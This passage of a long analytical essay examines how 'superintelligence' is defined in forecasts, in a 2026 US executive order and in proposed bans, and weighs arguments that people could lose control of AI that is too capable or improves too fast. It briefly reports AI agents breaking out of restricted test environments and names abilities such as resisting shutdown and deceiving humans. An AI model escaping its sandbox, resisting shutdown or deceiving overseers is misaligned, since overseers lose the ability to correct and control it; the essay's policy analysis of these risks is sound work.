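| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | ASI | Perhaps 2031 to 2036 |
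| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by the 90th-percentile definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasts by Musk, Amodei and Hinton come from the QbitAI round-up, and Altman's comes from a TechCrunch headline on Metaculus. These short reports leave out any conditions the speakers attached. Only three of the twelve rows (Musk's, Hinton's and the AI Futures Project's second) are about AI that at least surpasses the best people. A headline writer could call almost any of the others a forecast of "human-level AI".

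The Metaculus medians look contradictory when combined. The platform's forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later. That puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their date for general AI. This is partly because medians don't add up exactly and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The criteria may also matter. The designer Andy Matuschak quotes Metaculus criteria that mention assembling a model, which a superintelligence without a body could fail to do. He thinks the criteria sound more like "a weak ASI" than AGI.

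### Two forecasters with the same beliefs

An invented example shows how much of a disagreement can come from the word alone. Ana and Ben have discussed AI for years and agree about everything they expect to happen:

| Milestone | Year by which both give it a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| AI matches a typical office worker at most computer tasks | 2027 |
| AI does all AI research without people | 2028 |
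| AI outperforms the best individual at virtually every cognitive task | 2032 |
| AI outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain | 2038 |

A journalist asks Ana and Ben when superintelligence will arrive. Ana says 2028, using the self-improvement criterion, and Ben says 2038, using the standard of Genewein and colleagues. The journalist reports that experts are ten years apart and gives their average, 2033, although neither of them forecast either milestone for that year.

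Ana and Ben could discover their mistake by trying to bet against each other. Whichever milestone they chose, both would want the same side of the bet at the same odds. They disagree about which milestone should be called superintelligence, and no future event will settle that.

Carla also says 2028, but she means Ben's milestone, AI that outperforms large groups of experts. She seems to agree with Ana, yet she expects that milestone ten years earlier than Ana or Ben does. Comparing forecast dates therefore shows whether people agree about the facts only if they mean the same milestone.

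The mistake could affect policy. A minister who hears only Ben's answer may conclude that nothing urgent will happen before 2038. But Ben also expects AI to take over AI research in 2028, and the minister might have wanted safeguards in place by then.

### When a definition guarantees the forecast

If someone defines superintelligence as the product of an intelligence explosion, their prediction that it will arrive suddenly is true by definition and doesn't forecast the speed of AI progress. If machines slowly overtook people in every field over thirty years, the forecaster could still say they weren't superintelligent, because no explosion had produced them.

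Clear published examples of this mistake are hard to find. Vinge came close in 1993 when he called the runaway, which is fast by definition, the essence of the singularity, but he also gave separate reasons to expect a runaway. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says in its title that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027, but its main forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher. That system could begin to improve AI in 2027 without causing an explosion, depending on the returns to research. The forecasters also model what would happen after automation, so they don't rely on definition alone to get from the milestone to an explosion.

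A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away if a "software-only singularity" occurs, meaning runaway progress driven by better software without extra chips. The forecast is legitimate with that condition attached, but quoting "about a year" without it would assume the intelligence explosion that the forecast was supposed to support. The AI Impacts survey avoided this problem by asking about an intelligence explosion separately. The median respondent thought the argument for one had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

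### When the threshold moves

Nobody can score a forecast if people change the threshold after a system has met it. This has not clearly happened with superintelligence, because no system has yet met a demanding published definition. Epoch AI's decision to drop a chart-making task from its office tests shows how it could. Someone who had predicted that AI would pass every task by 2027 would need to know whether the prediction covered the old list or the new one.

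A forecast date also depends on the conditions the forecaster assumes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. If a government had paused AI development in 2027, readers could not have told whether a missed date meant the forecast was wrong. The project decided to assume the fastest technically feasible progress in future forecasts and edited the materials to match.

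This choice makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but they no longer predict what will happen if governments or companies intervene. The project itself called for intervention in November, proposing an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

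Fixed rules like Metaculus's prevent people from moving a threshold, but they may not match what people mean by "AGI". Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small prediction market on whether the system that satisfies Metaculus's general AI question will deserve to be called AGI. Its price implied a 76% chance that the market's creator would decide the system does not. A correct forecast on Metaculus's question could therefore still be wrong about AGI.

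Whoever scores a vague forecast has to choose the threshold. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss. The verdict is sensible, but the scorer had to decide what "smarter" meant. Musk now gives 2026 or 2027 for much the same event, and whoever scores that prediction will have to make the same decision.

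### What people still disagree about

Some disagreement remains even when forecasters use the same definition. LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. METR measures this with a standard set of tasks, so forecasters had little room to interpret the question differently. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

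Experts also disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from the uncertainty that each expert expressed. Some experts may have read the same words differently, but that is unlikely to explain all the differences on questions as concrete as many of the panel's.

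The AI Futures Project expects its milestone sooner than LEAP's experts expect theirs, even though its milestone requires higher performance. A system better than top experts at virtually all tasks, as the AI Futures Project requires, would almost certainly outperform a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of them, as LEAP requires, so LEAP's milestone should come first. But the AI Futures Project gives its milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the median LEAP expert gives LEAP's only about a 20% chance by 2039 (25% of 80%).

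Other details explain some of this gap. LEAP requires a commercial release, sets a limit on cost and allows for a slowdown. Its experts also answered in spring, before METR's report on Anthropic. But a company would have a strong reason to sell a system that could do all office work, and these details seem unlikely to account for more than a decade. The two groups probably disagree about how fast AI will improve.

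Much of the AI Futures Project's expectation of fast progress is recent. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Lifland and colleagues then concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%.

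That figure depends on METR's disputed estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that the share is below 50%, the pace would have risen to more than 1.5 times the old rate even without AI, so AI would have multiplied it by less than 1.33 to reach the doubled pace. Better records from Anthropic might settle this argument, but changing the definition of superintelligence could not.

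Even with the same milestone and evidence, the forecast date depends on the method. The project's simpler extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. People may also disagree about the time between milestones. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster expected the automation of coding sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did, but expert-level AI later, so neither has "shorter timelines" overall.

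METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a way to separate these disagreements. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters considered the same hypothetical test results and predicted what would follow. If two people accept the same results but give different answers, they disagree about what such results mean for the speed of research and for society, not about whether AI will achieve them.

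Mathematics offers a rare opportunity to check old forecasts against a clear milestone. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years. Two years later, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. AI did so in 2026 with the Navier–Stokes proof. The researchers' forecast was clearly too late, but mathematics is AI's strongest field, so the result doesn't show that their date for AI doing *every* task is wrong by a similar amount.

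Broader attempts to score forecasts seem to conflict. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The AI Forecast Ledger had counted only one of five settled predictions as correct by September 2026. The predictions it counted as misses include Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

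The two results are compatible. The Ledger selects prominent predictions and marks each right or wrong, so an event that comes six months late counts as a miss. Todd looks at how late events were and suggests that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. That rule applies to near-term products and tests, which arrive often enough for people to learn from their errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record at predicting AGI itself, and the same is true of superintelligence under any definition.

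## How laws and government orders define the word

US officials, legislators and campaigners have defined superintelligence so differently that one definition covers a chess program and another covers no existing machine. A vague threshold has more serious effects in a law than in a forecast, because the law determines which machines a company may build and, under one American proposal, who could go to prison.

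### Executive Order 14434

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a fact sheet issued the same day, describes the order as requiring federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that follows the change, quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

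The order takes its definition from an existing law, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), and applies the new name to everything that law calls AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the law's definition of AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives defined by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition sets no performance standard and does not compare AI with humans. A spam filter meets it by predicting whether a message is junk and deciding where to put it, so it now counts as Super Intelligence in federal documents.

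The order's stated reasons concern a much smaller group of systems. According to the White House, "today's frontier systems" do more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity". That might justify a new name for the strongest models, but not for simpler systems such as spam filters. The White House is also describing machines that help people, whereas the older sense of superintelligence requires machines that surpass them. Trump has called the new term "much more accurate", but Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find it more aspirational than accurate.

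The borrowed definition may leave out some machines that Bostrom would have called superintelligent. It covers systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", and one fear about superintelligence is that it might pursue objectives of its own. The statute would probably still cover such a system if people gave it its first objectives. But Congress wrote the definition for ordinary software and didn't need to consider the question.

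The order could still lead to a new legal definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the draft should be proposed legislation and may include changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. The draft goes to the president first, so it could exist even if no one outside the government has seen it. On 6 December Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the order's meaning of the term.

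Changing only the name would have very little effect, but changing the scope too could have large effects because other laws depend on the definition of AI. Wiley lists several that might need amending, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions behind the National Institute of Standards and Technology's work on AI standards. If Congress defined SI as AI that outperforms humans and replaced "AI" with "SI" in those laws, the institute could lose its mandate to write standards for ordinary hiring software, because that software doesn't outperform a good recruiter.

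For now, the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. The same program can therefore be called AI in the law that governs it and SI in the next government tender. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes this as a terminology problem for people who run companies' AI governance programmes. Wiley adds that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws. These problems are real but modest, and a glossary would deal with most of them.

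Agencies have changed their vocabulary unevenly. Inside the Suits found that on 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times but never "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled SI.gov and no longer used "AI". Giella reports that in December the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, called it an effort on "Super Intelligence" but then used "AI" four times. The White House fact sheet applied the new name retroactively, referring to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order.

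The day after Trump signed the order, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump* (Carrasco, 2026) reports Newsom's argument that a new name neither reduces the technology's risks nor improves its regulation. That is true, but keeping the old name does neither of those things either. The better argument for Newsom's order is that it lets California's agencies keep using the same term as the state's existing rules.

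Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objects to the new usage because legislators need the word for something else. In early December, Lieu predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that was close to, or had reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". This keeps the older sense of the word, but it would also include models that only come close to superintelligence and exclude any superintelligence that is not a language model.

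Lieu's objection matters because other members of Congress want to ban what the executive branch now says it supports. In November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence permanently. They disagree about AI policy, but these statements don't show it, because the term covers spam filters in Trump's statement but not in Sanders's. A poll asking voters whether they support "super intelligence" would have the same problem.

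### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September, six days before Trump's order. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

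Published accounts of the bill differ on whether a banned system must surpass people or only match them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the banned systems as those that "surpass human intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. When the sponsors unveiled the bill, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it would ban AI that "exceeds" human cognition.

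Only the text of the bill can settle this. The summary is the best guide to what the sponsors first intended, because it is the only one of the three written like a legal definition. The word in Roll Call may reflect a later change to the bill or be a reporter's shorthand.

The difference matters because, under the "match" wording, a law whose title mentions only superintelligence would also ban AGI. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, such a system could be a Level 2 "Competent AGI", three levels below artificial superintelligence. It might already exist. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, a remark a prosecutor could quote in court.

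Even if the word in the text is "exceed", two of the five questions remain open. "Human cognitive performance" could mean a typical adult's or the best expert's, and "a broad range" could mean a dozen fields or nearly all of them. Both phrases are looser than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", so the bill might cover a system that surpasses people in medicine, law and engineering but can't do an everyday task such as planning a child's birthday party.

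The summary also covers any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold. Without this clause, a company could keep a superintelligence outside the definition by switching off one ability before each inspection and switching it on again afterwards.

But "easily" is hard to define. Suppose a model falls short of human experts when it spends a dollar of computing power on each question, and beats them when it spends a thousand. The user has changed only a setting, not the model's parameters. If that counts as an easy modification, the model is illegal even when it runs on the one-dollar budget. If it doesn't, the developer could legally sell a superintelligence with the budget set low. A law could address this by stating the largest budget that inspectors should use in tests.

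A system also meets the bill's definition, without any comparison to people, if it can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The summary's examples are overthrowing or undermining the US government. This test fits the sponsors' arguments better than the comparison with humans does. Casar wants to ban "AI systems too powerful to control", and the sponsors' announcement relies on incidents in which AI agents broke out of company restrictions. A system can be hard to control without being more intelligent than people, and computer worms are a decades-old example.

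This clause is weak because nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Examiners can't let a system try to overthrow a government, so they would have to test parts of the task, such as breaking into computers or manipulating officials, and then judge whether a system that can do those parts could do the whole. The word "undermining" makes that judgement harder, because a good propaganda tool might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

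### Self-modification as a warning sign

The bill deals with self-improvement separately, outside the summary's definition of superintelligence. According to Roll Call, Casar drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to modify their own functions, deceive humans, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

So the bill uses the capability criterion to define superintelligence and treats self-modification as a sign that it may be near. This agrees with Good, who saw machines that design better machines as a consequence of ultraintelligence. The bill's approach also protects against both dangers in a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people controlling either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a system 1,000 times smarter than humans in every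 field. A law that covered only the second danger would not apply to a specialized system that was improving itself until its abilities had become general.

Still, the phrase "modify its own functions" is broad. An AI agent that writes a new software tool for itself, or saves notes that change how it handles the next task, has modified its own functions in an ordinary sense. Wang is worried about a loop that involves training a more capable successor. If the final text doesn't distinguish between the two, it will ban many of the coding assistants already on sale. The deception clause is also too broad, because it would cover poker programs, which have to bluff.

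The consequences appear to differ. The bill would create a cabinet-level agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, from other systems. Removal is much milder than destruction, so it can reasonably apply to more systems. But developers can't simply delete deception from a language model, because a model that understands what people believe can usually also work out how to mislead them.

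### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the call for a prohibition

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill appears to define artificial superintelligence much more narrowly, as a system that can act autonomously, at least matches humans across most kinds of cognitive work, and can modify itself. If so, the definition combines the capability and self-improvement criteria, as Wu's definition for Alibaba does, and excludes both expert systems that cannot modify themselves and self-improving systems that are skilled only in a narrow field.

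Joining conditions with "and" instead of "or" also changes how much a regulator has to prove. Suppose a dangerous system really has every property that the law mentions, and the regulator has an 80% chance of proving each one. If the chances are independent, the regulator proves all three of the Hawley–Blumenthal conditions with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The Sanders–Casar definition requires only one of two properties, human-level capability or the power to disempower humanity, so the regulator fails only if both proofs fail. The chance of success is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. (In practice the chances would not be independent, since a company that hid one property would probably hide the others, and the gap would be smaller.)

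The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the most demanding of these definitions in October 2025, in a statement about AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition but clearer about the comparison, since "all humans" includes the best expert in each field. It still sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

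The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed the statement. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to stop the building of new data centres, quotes the statement's call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in", whereas the Sanders–Casar ban would be permanent.

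A vague threshold is safer in a statement of principle than in a criminal law, because the signers are agreeing on a direction and nobody has to decide whether a particular model violates it. Like the definition, the two conditions for lifting the prohibition would have to be made more precise before they could become law. Someone would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus and how to measure public support.

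| Text | Performance required | Role of self-modification | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | None | None | A new name |
| Sanders–Casar summary | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | A separate warning sign in the bill | A permanent ban, and destruction of the system |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least matches humans in most cognitive work | Apparently required, along with autonomy | Evaluation of risks |
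| Future of Life Institute statement | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | None | A prohibition until two conditions are met |

### Three systems under each definition

Applying the definitions to particular machines shows how far apart they are. Take three systems:

- **A current frontier model**, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which is much stronger in mathematics and programming than in office work.
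- **An imagined AGI** that exactly equals the median adult at every cognitive task and is better at none. Engineers build its successors.
- **A chess program**, which beats every human at chess and can do nothing else.

| Definition | Frontier model | AGI equal to the median human | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sanders–Casar, if the text says "match or exceed" | Arguable | Covered | Not covered |
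| Sanders–Casar, if the text says "exceed" | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sanders–Casar, precursor characteristics | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, all three conditions | Probably not covered | Covered only if autonomous and able to modify itself | Not covered |
| Future of Life Institute | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The chess program makes decisions in a virtual environment, so it meets the executive order's definition. Every other definition excludes it by requiring broad ability or a danger that chess doesn't involve.

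If the Sanders–Casar text uses "match" and the standard is a typical person, the imagined AGI is illegal and the agency must supervise its destruction. If the text uses "exceed", the AGI is not a superintelligence, because it is never better than the median adult. It would still have a precursor characteristic because, like the median adult, it could tell a convincing lie.

The frontier model is harder to classify, because its uneven abilities may or may not count as "a broad range". It writes better code, proves harder theorems and knows more law than a typical adult, and a prosecutor could call that a broad range. The defence could instead compare it with competent professionals and point to the charts and research reports it got wrong. Under the "exceed" wording, a court could therefore ban the frontier model but allow the AGI that is average at everything, even though that AGI could do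 every mental job an ordinary person can.

One AGI of median ability has no more chance of overthrowing a government than an ordinary person does, but a company running ten million coordinated copies that never slept or quit might have a much better chance. Whether the disempowerment clause applies would then depend on how many chips the company had and whether the law treats the copies as a single system. The summary uses the word "system" but does not define it.

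### Covering too much and too little

An overly broad definition does little harm in Trump's order, where it only changes a name, but could do far more in the Sanders–Casar bill. A person who broke the bill's ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". If "match" stays in the bill's text, those penalties might apply to people who sell or use models that are already helping doctors and mathematicians. The sponsors presumably don't want that result, since Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs.

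The definition is meant to cover every dangerous system, but its breadth could also weaken the ban. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids, and "a broad range of domains or tasks" is open to that challenge.

Critics also have objections that better drafting wouldn't remove. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement, because developers elsewhere could carry on. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, but the American pause would not depend on one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was needed. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president,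 Xi Jinping.

Supporters can reply that wrongly permitting a system is worse than wrongly banning one. People lose the benefits of a banned harmless system only until Congress amends the law, but if a permitted system takes control away from people, there may be no Congress able to amend the law. Sanders compares the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The sponsors also argue that leaving the matter to companies has failed. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and Sanders's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour those promises. Casar said that relying on an industry's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

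The reply is a good argument for accepting some false alarms, but it doesn't justify every broad definition. It applies only to systems that might be dangerous, and "matches humans across a broad range of tasks" is a poor test of danger. That test would flag a patient, honest AGI with the abilities of an average office worker but miss a narrow system that could design a pandemic virus. The bill covers the narrow system only through its list of precursor characteristics.

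Narrow definitions, by contrast, can be easy to evade or can take effect too late. A developer might avoid meeting the Hawley–Blumenthal conditions by leaving out one property, for example by having engineers approve each change that a system proposes to itself. The system would no longer count as modifying itself independently, but it would be nearly as powerful. The Future of Life Institute's definition is harder to evade by redesign, but a regulator who waited until a system significantly outperformed all humans at nearly everything would be trying to confiscate it after its developers, or the system itself, had gained an enormous advantage.

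Any ban based on capability has this timing problem, because a company learns what a model can do only after training it. A ban on *development* has to apply earlier, when the capability can only be predicted. The institute's 2023 open letter avoided the difficulty by asking laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a threshold that compares models with each other rather than with humans. But such thresholds go out of date quickly, and every leading model of 2026 exceeds that one. Sanders and Casar would instead require companies to submit their plans to the new agency before development and obtain its approval before release.

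That approval process makes a broad definition of superintelligence less necessary. If the agency can already inspect every advanced system and order developers to remove dangerous abilities, Congress could reserve the permanent ban for AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every domain, or that could disempower humanity, without leaving weaker systems unregulated. A bill that only sets up evaluations could use a much lower threshold, since testing a harmless system is a small burden. The two bills seem to have their definitions backwards, because the one that imposes prison sentences defines superintelligence more loosely than the one that sets up a programme of tests.

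## What the definition changes in the debate about catastrophic risk

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence hope to prevent a catastrophe, but people who expect a catastrophe give two different reasons. Some think nobody could control a system far more capable than people. Others think AI that improved itself would change too fast for people to notice and correct its faults. The word "superintelligence" covers both kinds of AI, so evidence for one argument can look like evidence for the other.

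Alexandr Wang of Meta treated self-improvement and superintelligence separately in a warning he posted on X on 22 November 2026. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes one sentence about unconstrained self-improvement and another about AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Only the second uses the word "superintelligence". This is consistent with *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Wang wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt and which defines superintelligence by capability alone.

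Both sentences describe extremes. Few people would expect to control a process with no constraints or a machine a thousand times smarter than they are, and "1000x", like Masayoshi Son's 10,000, has no unit. The warning therefore gives little idea of how much self-improvement, or how large a lead over humans, would be too much.

Wang also linked the two dangers, saying that superintelligence could advance research too fast for humans to understand or monitor (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*). That may well be true, but it is a prediction about what a very capable system would do, and each danger could arise without the other.

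### Too capable to control

The first argument runs as follows:

1. Companies may build AI that is far more capable than people at planning, persuasion, science and breaking into computers.
2. To control a system, people have to recognise when it is doing something harmful and be able to stop it.
3. People could not reliably do both with a system so far above them.
4. So people would not be in control of such a system.

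The argument doesn't depend on who designed the system or whether it is still improving. It would apply even to a hypothetical machine that never changes, if that machine outperformed every specialist by a large enough margin.

Many versions of the argument for catastrophic risk add that the system's goals might conflict with human interests. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI leave this premise out. They write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

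Conitzer offers an analogy with dogs. An owner can find out whether a dog would rather eat or go to the park, but can't usefully ask it whether the household should move to Japan or Turkey, so even a devoted owner makes that decision without the dog.

Conitzer describes three outcomes if self-improvement really takes off. In the mildest, AI hacks computers and proves theorems far more easily than now but rarely acts outside the digital world. In the middle one, it runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow. In the most extreme, it uses concepts people can't grasp. Premise 3 is much more convincing for this last outcome than for the other two. Some researchers doubt that such an AI is possible, because they think humans can eventually understand anything, however slowly. Conitzer isn't so sure, and suspects that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human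 intuition.

A more practical objection is that a system can outthink people without being able to overpower them. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power leads to this objection. Sienicki and Sienicki develop it by listing what else a dangerous autonomous system would probably need, including access to the outside world and the ability to keep running. Sienicki and Sienicki also deny that every capable AI must seek power. Money, computers and continued operation would help with many goals, but whether a system pursues them depends on its design and the constraints on it.

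This is a good objection to the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but it becomes weaker as companies connect AI to more email accounts, bank accounts and laboratories. They have good commercial reasons to do so, because being unable to act on anything helps keep an assistant safe but also makes it less useful.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument covers only some of the ways people could lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI system that doesn't surpass humans in every domain could still cause serious control problems if enough organisations relied on it or if it made important decisions.

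The conclusion also falls short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future, which people might survive in comfort. Anyone who argues that a loss of control would lead to one of these has to explain how the harm would spread and why attempts to stop it or recover from it would fail. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence for the first premise but not for these later steps.

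### Too fast to correct

The second argument has different premises:

1. AI that ran its own development could build successors much faster than people can.
2. People need time to find a fault in a model, work out its cause and correct it.
3. A faulty model can pass its fault on when it designs, trains and tests its successor.
4. So faults could build up faster than people corrected them, until people lost control.

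At the start, the AI only has to be faster than people at research. The argument applies to the self-improving specialist, which can build better AI but can't draft a contract. Dario Amodei relies on the second premise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

Recent experience supports that premise. Conitzer notes that in the past two years, leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. On the third premise, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warn that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour their developers don't intend) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

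The usual objection is that self-improvement might not be fast. The returns to research may be too low, or the process may "fizzle out", as Conitzer puts it, and leave somewhat better AI of a familiar kind. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* criticises as misleading the analogies that make rapid progress seem inevitable. In a popular one, someone pours water into the bed of Lake Michigan and doubles the amount every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see, but after 85 the lake is full. One reason to agree with Brookings is that the analogy fixes the doubling rate in advance, and nobody knows that rate for AI research.

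But the speed argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. If people need six months to understand a new model and a laboratory produces one every two months, they will fall behind even if the pace never increases. A low value of *r* would eventually slow the laboratory down, but perhaps not in the first few years.

A better objection is that the laboratory could wait. People own the chips and decide when to start each training run, so they could slow development to the pace of checking. But they might not choose to. At a meeting Conitzer attended, some people compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each company or country would rather start it than hold back. Others thought the comparison was wrong.

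Some researchers hope to speed up the checking instead, by having AI do AI safety research. Conitzer welcomes some help from AI but thinks fully automating the work is close to a contradiction in terms. Building an AI to take over all of it would be the last piece of safety research people did, and everything would depend on how well they did it.

Sienicki and Sienicki's "capability–control gap" shows how the two arguments differ:

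$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> is the ability of people and institutions to understand, restrict and interrupt them. The capability argument is about the size of *G*, and the speed argument is about how quickly *G* grows.

Suppose people lose control when the gap *G* reaches 10 on some invented scale. A company with a frozen system and a gap of 15 has already lost control. A company with a gap of 2 that widens by 2 a month has four months left. Slowing down could gain the second company time but wouldn't help the first. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has a scale for either quantity, and that a widening gap can still be safe, so the formula is useful for separating the arguments but can't predict a date.

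### OpenAI's limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a safety proposal. Reece immediately noticed that Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman were more concerned with how much smarter than people it should become.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to everyone so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It reports that when one of its agents broke out of a restricted test environment in September, the company paused work on its strongest models and lost ground to competitors as a result.

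In their proposal, Altman and Brockman assume that AI will surpass people and ask how far beyond them it should go. A safety limit needs a figure for this margin, which a recruitment page can leave vague. They don't give one, though they think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

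For a measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

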